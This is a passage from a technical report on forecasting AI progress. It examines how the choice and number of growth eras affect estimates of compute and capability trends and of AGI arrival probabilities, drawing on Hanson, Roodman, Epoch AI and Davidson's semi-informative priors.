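Bauwens and colleagues describe an alternative in which each regime's parameters come from a distribution centred on the previous regime, which would centre the next AI era on 5.7 months. They note that the two versions give similar results when the between-regime variance is large, as it tends to be when there are few breaks. The range is then so wide that moving its centre by a factor of two hardly matters.

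A third option is to assume that the size of the speed-up repeats. The economist Robin Hanson did this for the world economy, with about as few eras as AI has, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He assembled 54 estimates of world product going back to two million BC and fitted them with three modes of steady exponential growth, joined by transitions that could be sudden or gradual. In his preferred fit, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, while the industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years. For comparison with an earlier period, he added the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years.

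Each mode grew roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Hanson assumed the next speed-up would come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, and used the three past values as samples from it. Dividing 6.3 years by each gave a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

Three similar numbers are weak evidence of a narrow distribution, as with two clinical trials that agree. Applying the prediction formula to the logs of Hanson's three speed-ups gives a 95% range of 3 days to 8 weeks for the next era's doubling time. That is still fast, but it depends on including the brain-size mode, which Hanson says is not directly comparable. Without that mode there are only two speed-ups, and the range becomes 50 minutes to 12 years. The upper end is slower than the industrial mode, so two speed-ups are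 not enough to rule out a slowdown at the next transition.

The precision also depends on how the modes are joined. Hanson's other model added four exponentials and fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. Its speed-ups were far less regular, so the same method put the next mode's doubling time between 0.05 and 4 years, an 80-fold range. Hanson first announced the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), with a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of the final paper, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days, not years.

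Hanson checked his forecasts by refitting the models to data up to 1900. The four-exponential model then predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold. But this tests whether a model can extend a mode that has already begun, which is easier than forecasting a new one.

A harder test would use the first two speed-ups to predict the industrial mode. They give a doubling time of 3.7 to 6.0 years, close to the fitted 6.3. But the fitted figure is itself partly a forecast, because the preferred model put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020. By then growth should have been about halfway to the new rate, with output doubling roughly every 13 years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that world product took 19 years to double from 2000.

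Roodman avoids the shortage of eras by not dividing history into eras. He treats growth since 10,000 BC as one random process in which a larger economy tends to grow faster, so every interval in the record helps to estimate the variability, including the long stretches between revolutions. The result looks far more precise, with an estimate of 0.55 for how strongly growth depends on size and a standard error of 0.05. But the fitted process also implies a probability of about 10 to the power of minus 69 that output never becomes infinite, and a median date of 2047 for when it does, though Roodman doesn't take infinite output literally. His standard errors are small because he assumes that one law held throughout, and a forecaster who believes in separate eras would doubt that assumption.

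*A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog *Cold Takes*, says that there are no very strong reasons to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern, but that Hanson's extrapolation is a reasonable best guess. A similar extrapolation for AI compute would have the next break repeat the 3.7-fold speed-up of the last one, cutting the doubling time from 5.7 months to about 1.5. Hanson had three speed-ups to work from, or two if the era of brain growth is excluded. Two AI eras give only one, and the standard deviation of a single number is undefined, so the prediction formula can't put any range around the 1.5 months.

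## How the choice of era boundaries changes the variance

The calculations so far take the eras as given, but people usually draw the boundaries after plotting the data, starting a new era where the slope seems to change. This makes the gap between eras look larger than it is and inflates the estimate of τ. Splitting one era into several similar ones lowers the estimate and makes it look much more precise than it is.

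### Picking the most striking date

Suppose progress never sped up. An analyst fits one line to the data before a candidate date and another to the data after it, then divides the gap between the two log rates by its standard error. If the analyst chose the date before looking at the data, the result is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and half of such gaps are smaller than 0.67 standard errors. An analyst who tries several dates and keeps the one with the largest result reports the largest of several draws. With five independent candidates, half of the reported gaps exceed 1.5 standard errors.

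This error also affects the estimate of τ. The best single estimate for two eras subtracts the squared standard errors from the squared gap, which removes only as much noise as a date chosen in advance would produce. With no true break, the estimate of τ is zero 68% of the time for a date chosen in advance, but only 15% of the time for whichever of five dates gives the largest gap. For the hypothetical noisy eras, with standard errors of 0.8, the median spurious gap grows from 2.1-fold to 5.6-fold. These figures, like the other estimates of τ below, are original calculations. Real candidate dates share most of their data, so a search over twenty neighbouring years is equivalent to far fewer than twenty independent tries.

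Deciding what counts as an era introduces a related bias. People tend to merge neighbouring stretches with similar slopes, so only large changes in slope are counted as boundaries. Suppose τ is 0.5, and historians recognise a new era only if the growth rate at least doubles or halves. They would miss about two thirds of the true changes, and estimating τ from the changes they kept would give about 0.79.

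### Cutting one era into several

Now suppose the doubling time was exactly 21.3 months before 2010 and has been exactly 5.7 months ever since. An analyst cuts the deep-learning era into pieces and counts each as an era. If there are k eras in total and the log gap between the two rates is d, the standard deviation of the observed rates is

S = d / √k

The table applies the earlier formulas for τ and for the next era's doubling time to this case.

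| Pieces of the deep-learning era | S | 95% interval for τ | Next era's doubling time, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.42–30 | 15 seconds–1.8 million years |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.40–4.8 | 6 days–32 years |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.35–1.7 | 1.2 months–3.7 years |
| 9 | 0.42 | 0.29–0.76 | 2.4–17 months |

The last row looks precise enough to be a usable forecast only because it counts the same trend nine times. The formulas assume that each era is an independent draw, which isn't true of consecutive pieces of one trend.

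Published histories of AI disagree about the number of eras. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, count five since 1943, with boundaries in 1956, 1986, 2012 and 2017. They place the boundaries where the dominant method changed, so growth rates needn't change there. If compute grew at only the two familiar rates, using their four eras since 1956 would lower the upper limit for τ from 30 to 2.8 without adding any evidence.

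### 2010 or 2012

Moving the main compute boundary by two years changes the estimate of τ only slightly. Many histories start the deep-learning era in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that easily beat older techniques. Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010 but fitted the trends with each date. Moving the boundary from 2010 to 2012 changes the doubling time before it from 21.3 to 19.6 months and the doubling time after it from 5.6 to 5.7 months. The best estimate of τ falls from 0.94 to 0.87, and its 95% interval changes from 0.40–30 to 0.38–28.

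They also had reasons for choosing 2010 that didn't depend on the slopes. By then researchers commonly trained large models on graphics chips, some networks were already as deep as AlexNet, and speech-recognition researchers were turning to deep learning. An analyst who dates a boundary from outside evidence is less free to pick the date that gives the largest gap. The gap here is also 5.6 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce even if an analyst tried a hundred independent dates and kept the largest gap.

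Data from after a boundary was drawn are a cleaner test, since they can't have influenced its placement. Epoch AI found that the compute of notable models grew 4.4-fold a year from February 2022, when the three-era paper appeared, to May 2024. That is a doubling every 5.6 months, almost exactly the paper's figure, although the 90% interval for annual growth was wide (1.5-fold to 11.8-fold).

### The disputed third era

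The evidence for a separate large-scale trend is much weaker. Sevilla and colleagues assigned a system to this trend if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years of that system. An early objection was that this just relabels the few models that used the most compute each year. The objection is reasonable, because a cut-off on relative size would produce a "large-scale" group even if every system belonged to one trend.

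Sevilla and colleagues reply that from about 2016 companies spent far more on a few flagship projects than earlier trends would have predicted, including an estimated $35 million on AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. Compute for the remaining models kept doubling every five to six months before and after 2016, which also suggests that the flagships were a separate group. But they accept that 13 systems could reasonably go in either group. When they lowered the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54, the large-scale group grew from 20 systems to 32, and its doubling time rose only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. So the slope is fairly robust to the threshold, though this doesn't settle whether the group is a separate era.

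Defining the frontier differently changes the slope considerably. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, which used three times as much data, defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by compute when released. Growth in their compute slowed around 2018 to 4.2-fold a year, a doubling every 5.8 months, so on this definition the latest frontier era has almost the same pace as the deep-learning trend. The estimate excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, and including them would lengthen the doubling time to about 7 months.

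The number of eras also depends on which models the analyst includes. For all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI found that no kind of break fit robustly better than a single exponential. For the ten largest language models at any time, it found a slowdown around mid-2020. It also raised the possibility that compute growth has been accelerating smoothly over the longer run, in which case there are no eras with constant rates to compare.

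For τ, what matters is whether a third era exists at all, since its exact pace hardly affects the upper limit.

### The break as it looked in 2019

An estimate of the deep-learning break made in 2019 would have been much larger. Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI reported in 2018, based on 15 systems, that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. A 2019 addendum by their colleagues put the earlier doubling time at about two years. Together these figures imply a sevenfold break rather than a 3.7-fold one, which raises S from 0.93 to about 1.4.

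The end date affected the estimate more than the small sample did. When Sevilla and colleagues refitted nearly the same period with 31 systems, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. In their data, a single line from AlexNet in 2012 to early 2022 gives 5.7 months. Splitting it at AlphaZero, another game-playing system, in December 2017 gives 3.7 months before the split and 4.5 after. Both shorter lines are steeper than the single line because they don't have to meet, and the first ends about 20 times higher than the second begins. An analyst who treated them as separate eras would conclude that compute grew faster in both eras than over the whole decade.

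The 3.4-month doubling time estimated in 2018 did not last. Sevilla and colleagues think the estimate mixed two trends, with the new large-scale systems making the fitted line too steep. Epoch AI similarly found that the two largest AlphaGo systems make frontier growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

### A break in capabilities

Researchers have also found a break in measures of what AI systems can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the difference between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and it estimates both together. It then fits two connected lines to the leading models' capabilities over time and estimates the date when the slope changes.

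The best date for the boundary was April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. The ratio is 1.95, just short of the preset twofold threshold for declaring an acceleration. If the slopes were known exactly, this ratio would make S about 0.47, half the figure for compute.

Ho and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration. It still reported one 38% of the time on average, and 14% to 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend the method only for flagging possible accelerations. A ratio of 1.95 found by searching is therefore weak evidence on its own.

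Later models provide better evidence. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version of the measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data extended back to December 2021, Epoch AI estimated growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, though it advises caution about scores from before 2023. The frontier rose from 155.1 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. This rise came after Ho and colleagues had found their break, so the faster rate held in data they had not used to choose its date.

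The trend seems to have held through the autumn too. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI projected the frontier to the end of the year. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 166. The projected line reaches that score in late September, and the 90% prediction range includes it for any date from then until mid-December. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index by November.

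### One new era or two overlapping curves

The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures and tests how well each predicts later scores. On three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate. The fourth measure, built from machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that did mostly cover programming and mathematics, which AI companies have worked hardest to improve.

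Splitting the models by type also changes the estimated break. In the September data, the estimated rate is 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others, a ratio of a little over two. The two groups overlap in time, as the regular and large-scale compute trends do. There is also a jump of nearly 5 points between the lines in September 2024, or about nine months of progress at the older rate. The hierarchical model describes each era only by its rate, so it can't represent this jump. If an analyst fits two connected lines instead, some of the jump can show up as faster growth.

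A rival account does without constant rates. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, use data from the research group METR on how long a task, measured by the time a human expert needs, a model can complete half the time. They model this length as

h = γ_1 · base · (1 + γ_2 · reasoning)

where base and reasoning capability each follow an S-shaped curve over time, and γ_1 and γ_2 set their contributions. Each curve starts out exponential and eventually levels off. When one technology slows down, a newer one can keep the product growing, so the total may look like steady exponential growth for a while. Their fit puts the inflection point, where a curve stops getting steeper, in November 2024 for base capability and in June 2026 for reasoning. They offer this as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast, and say that continued exponential growth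 is also plausible.

So far the slowdown hasn't appeared in the index. The percentage growth of an S-shaped curve is already falling when it reaches its inflection point, and Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rises roughly in line with the logarithm of METR's task length. The frontier should therefore have been slowing by June 2026. It rose 14.8 points a year from the first reasoning models in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5. A mild slowdown could still be hidden in the scatter between models. But if Ge and colleagues are right, an era's rate depends partly on which stretch of the curve the analyst chooses, and τ reflects that choice as well as any real differences between eras.

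### Uncertainty about the date

A boundary's date is itself an estimate, but the standard errors in the hierarchical model usually treat it as known. The full variance of an era's estimated rate has two parts:

variance of rate = average variance with the date fixed + variance of the fitted rate across possible dates

Uncertainty about where an era begins can make its growth rate very hard to estimate. When Epoch AI tested for an acceleration in notable models' compute after 2010, the best break date was December 2018, but its 90% interval ran from November 2013 to October 2023. Because a late break leaves only a few months of data to fit, the 90% interval for growth after the break ran from 3.9-fold to more than 100,000-fold a year.

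*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes this second part in its intervals. It compares how well 20 AI models and human experts design machine-learning experiments on eight tasks. Its main measure is a compute multiplier, the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needed. A test for a break at an unknown date found one at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date and has doubled every 3.0 months since.

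Jaffe and Sherburn computed intervals from 1,000 random resamples, drawing first the tasks and then the runs within each task. In every resample they searched for the break again and refitted both lines. Sometimes the break date moves and changes both doubling times, so the intervals reflect uncertainty about the date as well as the scores. The 95% interval is 6.6 to 54 months for the doubling time before the break and 1.7 to 5.0 months for the one after it.

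If we treat the two intervals as independent and roughly normal in logs, the gap is 4.7-fold, or about 2.6 standard errors. The best estimate of τ is 1.0, with a 95% interval of 0.23 to 35. The low end is well below the 0.38 from the compute data, even though the measured break is larger.

Searching for the break date again in every resample widens the intervals but doesn't correct the bias towards large gaps, because each search selects the strongest break and the estimates still centre on a selected gap. The resampling also uses the same models throughout, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a different set of releases would have put the break elsewhere. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the break was very unlikely to be noise (p < 0.001). But when they scored the same runs by final result, ignoring the computing time used, they found no significant break (p = 0.12) and a steady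 doubling every 14.6 months, so an analyst using that measure would count one era instead of two.

### Whether eras are draws at all

Even with perfect boundaries, the model still needs the eras to be exchangeable, which is doubtful if each era builds on the last. Suppose the log rate of era j follows a steady trend plus random variation:

θ_j = α + βj + e_j

Here α is a constant, β is the change from one era to the next, and the random part e_j has standard deviation σ. The expected value of S² is then σ² + β²/2 for two eras and σ² + β² for three. If the model has no trend term, all of this variance goes into τ, which then combines steady change with random variation. Two eras aren't enough to separate them, because a trend with no randomness fits the 3.7-fold compute break exactly as well as random variation with no trend.

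The history of the technology gives good reasons to reject exchangeability. Developers build reasoning models on base models, and Ge and colleagues argue that reasoning can't exist without a strong base model. Neighbouring eras also share hardware, methods and staff. A forecaster would therefore expect the next era to resemble the present one more than the decades before 2010, but a model that treats eras as exchangeable gives both equal weight.

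However, exchangeability describes what a forecaster knows, so it doesn't require eras to be generated at random. Knowing that eras build on each other doesn't tell the forecaster whether the next one will be faster or slower. A new era inherits better tools, but earlier eras may have used up the easy gains. Epoch AI suggests this may be why growth in frontier compute slowed in 2018. Before then, experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so developers could scale up quickly, whereas later growth needed large dedicated clusters.

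So the assumption is easier to defend for the direction of the next change than for the independence of neighbouring eras. But replacing it with a straight-line trend increases the estimated random variation. If the rates of the three published compute eras are treated as exact, the trend leaves a σ of 0.76, compared with 0.66 without a trend, because the third era was slower than the second. The trend also uses one of the two degrees of freedom, which raises the upper limit for the random variation from 4.2 to about 24.

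## What years without AGI say about differences between eras

Researchers can measure how fast compute grew in each era. The yearly chance of AGI is harder to study because nobody has built AGI, so the only data for each era are its length in years and a count of zero arrivals.

The calculations from here on are original unless credited to a source. They use Davidson's full definition of AGI, which also requires that the software cost no more than a human doing the same work, and they assume that nobody had built such AGI by the end of 2026. As in the compute data, the second era starts in 2010, so the first lasts 54 years (1956 to 2009) and the second has lasted 17 (2010 to 2026).

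Let λ_j be the rate at which AGI arrives in era j, in arrivals per year. For small values this is almost the same as the yearly chance. An era of T years passes without AGI with probability exp(−λT). If era 1 is again the deep-learning era and era 2 the period before it, the whole record has probability

exp(−17λ_1 − 54λ_2)

The record therefore constrains only the sum 17λ_1 + 54λ_2, not how the two rates compare. Suppose the yearly chance of AGI was 1 in 1,000 before 2010 and has been 1 in 100 since. The probability of no AGI over the whole period is then 0.80. A constant yearly chance of 1 in 317 gives the same probability, so it fits the record as well as the tenfold increase does.

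The limits on each rate are loose too. With 95% confidence, the yearly chance of AGI was below 5.4% before 2010 and has been below 16% since. The second limit is higher only because the era is shorter. Neither rate has a lower limit above zero, so the ratio between them could take any value.

### Fixing the mean or the median

The compute model can't use these data directly, because it needs the log of each era's estimated rate and the log of zero is minus infinity. But a forecaster can calculate how probable the record is for each value of τ without estimating each era's rate.

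Suppose the typical yearly chance of AGI is 1 in 200. If both eras had that rate, the record of 71 years without AGI would have probability exp(−71/200), or 0.70. Letting the rates differ between eras can raise or lower this probability, depending on whether "typical" refers to the mean or the median rate.

To hold the mean fixed, let each era's rate come from a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, with mean m and shape k. A smaller k means more spread. Averaging exp(−λT) over this distribution gives the probability that one era passes without AGI:

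(1 + mT/k)^(−k)

As k approaches zero, this approaches 1. We can hold the median fixed by making the log of the rate normal with standard deviation τ, as in the compute model. The next table compares the two distributions, with k set so that the log of the rate has the same standard deviation in both columns.

| Standard deviation of the log rate | Probability of no AGI, mean fixed at 1/200 | Probability of no AGI, median fixed at 1/200 |
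|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Without limit | 1 | 0.25 |

Because the mean is fixed and no rate can be negative, many eras with very low rates must balance a few with very high ones. In the row for 10, the median era has a yearly chance of AGI of about 1 in 32,000, so most eras pass without it.

With the median fixed, half of all eras have a rate above 1 in 200 however wide the distribution is, and widening it raises those rates. In the same row, about 30% of eras have a rate above one arrival per year. In the limit, each era is equally likely to have almost no chance of AGI or to be almost certain to produce it, so the probability that two eras both pass without AGI is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

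The difference comes from whether the mean or the median is fixed, not from the choice of distribution. If the log of the rate is normal and the mean is fixed, the figure for a standard deviation of 1 is 0.73, close to the gamma result.

Whether the record is evidence for or against differences between eras also depends on how optimistic the forecaster is. With the median fixed, 71 years without AGI favour extreme variance over none if a constant rate would give that record a probability below 0.25, which happens when the typical yearly chance is above about 1 in 51. Someone who thought AGI was fairly easy would therefore read the record as evidence that eras differ.

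At a typical chance of 1 in 200, years without AGI are weak evidence about variance between eras. They favour extreme variance by a factor of at most 1.4, or no variance by a factor of at most 2.8. A forecaster could easily choose between the mean and the median without noticing, because giving 1 in 200 as the chance in a randomly chosen year of AI research states a mean, while reusing the compute model fixes a median.

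### The starting point

The calculations so far have assumed a known typical rate. The compute model didn't, but it could use a flat prior on μ because the measured rates constrained μ. Years without AGI put no lower bound on the typical rate, because whatever τ is, the record becomes more probable as that rate falls towards zero. Under a flat prior on the rate's logarithm, the posterior therefore concentrates at zero, which implies that AGI will never arrive. To avoid this, a forecaster has to choose a prior that states how likely AGI seemed before anyone had tried to build it.

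Davidson's framework is built around such a number, the first-trial probability. In its simplest form each calendar year is one trial, with the same unknown chance of success every year, and the first-trial probability is the forecaster's estimate of that chance before the first trial. Each failure lowers the estimate. Write the first-trial probability as 1/N and the number of failures since the regime start-time as n. Then the chance that the next trial succeeds is

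1 / (N + n/v)

Here v is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1.

The first-trial probability is a mean, and v, the number of virtual successes, corresponds to k in the gamma formula. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/200, the chance of 71 failures in a row is 0.74, against 0.70 if the yearly chance were known to be 1/200. Davidson credits two of his reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, with linking v to reference classes, the sets of past projects that a forecaster compares with AGI. If AGI resembles several classes of very different difficulty, the forecaster should be less sure of the initial estimate and use a smaller v.

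Unlike the hierarchical model, Davidson's framework applies the same unknown chance to every year after the start-time, so the spread of that chance describes uncertainty about AGI as a whole and not differences between eras. In his framework, a start in 1956 amounts to complete pooling of the two eras, and a start in 2010 to no pooling.

### Counting or dropping the years before 2010

With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within the next h years has a simple formula. After n failures, the next trial fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n). Multiplying these probabilities over h years cancels all but the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance of at least one success is

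h / (N + n + h − 1)

The table uses it for the ten years after 2026, counting either all 71 failures or only the 17 since 2010.

| First-trial probability | All 71 failures | Only the 17 since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.93% | 0.97% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| 1/50 | 7.7% | 13% |
| 1/2 | 12% | 36% |

These are illustrations, not current forecasts. The framework excludes by design any evidence about what AI systems can do, which many forecasters would now start from.

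The break matters only when the first-trial probability is high compared with one divided by the number of years observed. Someone who started at 1/300 and watched 54 failures would have lowered the estimate to 1/354 by 2010. Moving the start-time to 2010 barely changes this, since it only returns the estimate to 1/300. Someone who started at 1/2 would have come down to 1/56, and the later start would return the estimate to 1/2. The ten-year forecast more than doubles only if the first-trial probability is above 1/28.

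Davidson favours a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100 and thinks anything above 1/50 would be hard to justify. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for a chance about which nothing is known, gives 1/2, which implies that researchers in 1956 had a 91% chance of achieving AGI within ten years. High values also make the years of failure count too strongly as evidence that AGI is impossible. If a forecaster initially gives 20% weight to AGI being impossible and otherwise uses a first-trial probability of 1/10, the failures up to 2020 raise that 20% to 67%, which Davidson finds implausible. Within his preferred range, dropping the years before 2010 multiplies the ten-year chance of AGI by 1.4 at most.

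With fewer virtual successes, each failure lowers the estimate more, so including the older era matters more. With half a virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/50, the ten-year chance of AGI is 4.9% when counting all the failures and 10% when counting only the recent ones.

A later start-time discards old failures, but it doesn't make the new era more promising than 1956 looked at the time. A forecaster who believes that deep learning made AGI easier to reach should also raise the first-trial probability for the new era, which can have a much larger effect. Raising it from 1/300 to 1/50 for an era starting in 2010 would increase the ten-year chance of AGI from 3.1% to 13%. The 17 failures since then are weak evidence about whether that increase is right, because they had a probability of 0.95 under the first value and 0.74 under the second.

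### Start-times in Davidson's report

Davidson tried five start-times between 5000 BC and 2000. He chose 2000 because that was roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain has. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raised his probability of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 19% when he used a first-trial probability of 1/50, but left it at 1.5% when he used 1/1,000.

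One could start counting trials in 5000 BC because people have always tried to automate their work. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.22%. But, as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out, the framework would then give any year in ancient times the same chance of producing AGI as a year today. Complete pooling distorts the estimate little over 71 years if the first-trial probability is low, but over seven thousand years it outweighs every other input.

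Davidson addresses this by counting ancient years as fractions of a trial. He weights each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, and scales the weights so that years since 1956 average one trial each. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as 139 to 220 trials, or 2–3% of a modern trial per year on average. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4–5%, compared with 8.9% if he counts only the years since 1956.

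The result resembles partial pooling in that old years count, but less than recent ones. But Davidson gives old years less weight by assuming that the yearly chance was lower in the past by a known ratio, while a hierarchical prior discounts them because the ratio is unknown.

Changing the definition of a trial has a similar effect on AI's own eras. In one version of Davidson's framework, a trial takes place each time the largest amount of compute spent on a single AI system rises by 1%. At the doubling times that Sevilla and colleagues estimated, compute doubled about 30 times between 1956 and 2009 and about 36 times from 2010 to 2026. The older era then accounts for 46% of the failures instead of 76%, even without a late start. This assumes that each doubling has the same chance of producing AGI in both eras, which the record can't confirm either.

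Starting the count later can also roughly correct for assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI. Davidson suggests starting in 1966 if AI researchers had no hope of success in their first ten years. He also tried a smoother alternative in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so the yearly chance starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly falls. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years fixed and used a first-trial probability of 1/300 for the simple model. Requiring two achievements raised the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9%. The yearly chance in this model changes a great deal without any break between eras, and a run of years without AGI isn't enough to tell such gradual change from a break.

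In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson concludes that the failures to develop AGI up to 2020 tend to keep the probability of AGI by 2036 below 15%, but don't justify putting it below 5%. Forecasters can reach a figure as low as 1% only if they thought AGI was very difficult from the start or use evidence that the framework leaves out.

### Averaging over start-times

Davidson assigns a weight to each of several sets of inputs, or rules, then raises or lowers each weight according to how well the rule predicted the failures so far.

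He uses the example of a button to show why the weights have to change. Suppose one theory gives each press a 50% chance of making a sound, and another says the button never makes one. Someone who gives each theory half the weight, and never revises the weights, gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, and so gives three silent presses in a row a 42% chance. But the same person also gives a 50% chance to the button staying silent forever, which is inconsistent, because permanent silence can't be more likely than three silent presses.

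Revising the weights after years without AGI reduces the weight on rules that gave early success a high probability. Suppose three rules start with equal weight and give first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. The failures up to 2020 cut the weight on the 1/10 rule to about 7%. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights stay fixed.

This penalty has little effect on rules with late start-times. Davidson paired a calendar-year rule that starts in 1956 with a compute rule whose trials began only shortly before 2020, giving each an initial weight of 50%. By 2020 the compute rule's weight had risen to 55%, because almost none of its predictions had been tested. In the detailed inputs to his central estimate, a rule of this kind receives all of the 15% weight given to late starts. Starting the calendar-year and researcher-year rules in 2000 as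 well raises the central estimate for 2036 only from 7.3% to 7.4%.

A late-start rule in effect assumes that AGI had no chance of arriving before the start date, so the earlier failures were certain. A hierarchical prior gives the older era its own rate, which could have been high, so the absence of AGI in that era needs explaining. Both approaches can make the older failures uninformative about the present rate, but they differ on whether those failures are evidence for a break between eras.

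The comparison starts with equal weights on two rules in each case. In Davidson's approach, the rules are a start in 1956 and a start in 2010. In a very simple hierarchical prior, they are one rate shared by both eras and two rates drawn separately from the same distribution. The table shows, after 71 failures, the weight on a break and the chance of AGI in the next ten years.

| First-trial probability | Weight on a start in 2010 | Ten-year chance | Weight on separate rates | Ten-year chance |
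|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 54% | 2.9% | 50% | 2.8% |
| 1/50 | 65% | 11% | 46% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 80% | 31% | 7% | 14% |

Years without AGI are evidence for a break between eras in Davidson's approach but evidence against one in the hierarchical model. In the hierarchical model, two separate rates would both have to be low to explain the record, while a shared rate would have to be low only once. With an optimistic prior, two low rates are much less probable than one, and the ten-year chance of AGI is less than half of what the late-start approach gives.

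At Davidson's central value of 1/300, though, the weight on separate rates stays at almost exactly 50%, where it began. A full hierarchical model would replace this choice between two rules with a continuous range of τ, and could then give the older failures partial weight. It would also give a distribution for future eras. But the posterior for τ would still be close to the hyperprior, so reporting it as an estimate would overstate how much the record had helped to determine it.

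Averaging the rules also hides how much they disagree. A ten-year figure of 14% could come from rules that all give about 14%, or from one rule at 12% and another at 36%, as in the bottom row. Someone deciding how much to spend on preparation might want to know which is the case.

Hanson opened his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by contrasting papers that set out their assumptions in the introduction with papers whose readers have to search for them. A start-time is easy to find and to argue about because it is a date. A reader who objects to 2010 can say what was happening in AI research before then. The choice of hyperprior on τ similarly determines how many of the older era's 54 years count, but few readers could work out that number from "half-normal with scale 1".

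## Supplying the missing information from outside

Medical statisticians who combine just two clinical trials can't learn the size of τ from them either, so they usually bring in outside information. It can come from a stated judgement or from records of similar problems, and these two sources can be wrong in different ways.

### Simulations with two studies

In *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016) compared ways of estimating the shared mean μ from two trials. They simulated pairs of trials with 25, 100 or 400 patients, which gave standard errors of 0.4, 0.2 or 0.1 on a log scale, and varied the true τ from 0 to 1. They checked how often each method's 95% interval contained the true μ.

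The standard method picks the best single value of τ and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated mean, as if τ were known. Because two estimates give little information about spread, the Hartung-Knapp method replaces 1.96 with 12.7, the matching value from a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom. The Bayesian method averages over possible values of τ, and Friede and colleagues tried it with half-normal hyperpriors of scale 0.5 and 1.

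The standard intervals contained μ too rarely, even when τ was only 0.1, partly because the best single estimate of τ is often zero. The standard interval contains μ only 70% of the time when τ is much larger than the standard errors, according to an original calculation.

The Hartung-Knapp intervals had the right coverage when the trials were equally large, but most were too long to be useful. They can also be far too short, because their width depends on the gap between the two estimates. Two trials that agreed exactly would give an interval of zero width. A modified version prevents this by never using a smaller standard error than the standard method, but it doesn't shorten the long intervals.

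The Bayesian intervals were much shorter than the Hartung-Knapp ones and had good coverage when the true τ was in the range the hyperprior made likely. With the scale at 0.5, coverage was reasonable for τ up to 0.5 and fell considerably above that. In a calculation made for this report, which assumes negligible measurement error, the coverage of this interval is about 94% at τ = 0.5 and about 80% at τ = 1.

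The compute data show the same pattern. The table gives intervals for the typical doubling time across all eras, which corresponds to μ.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.0–40 months |
| Hartung-Knapp | 2 hours–4,000 years |
| Bayesian, half-normal with scale 0.5 | 3.7–33 months |
| Bayesian, half-normal with scale 1 | 2.0–62 months |

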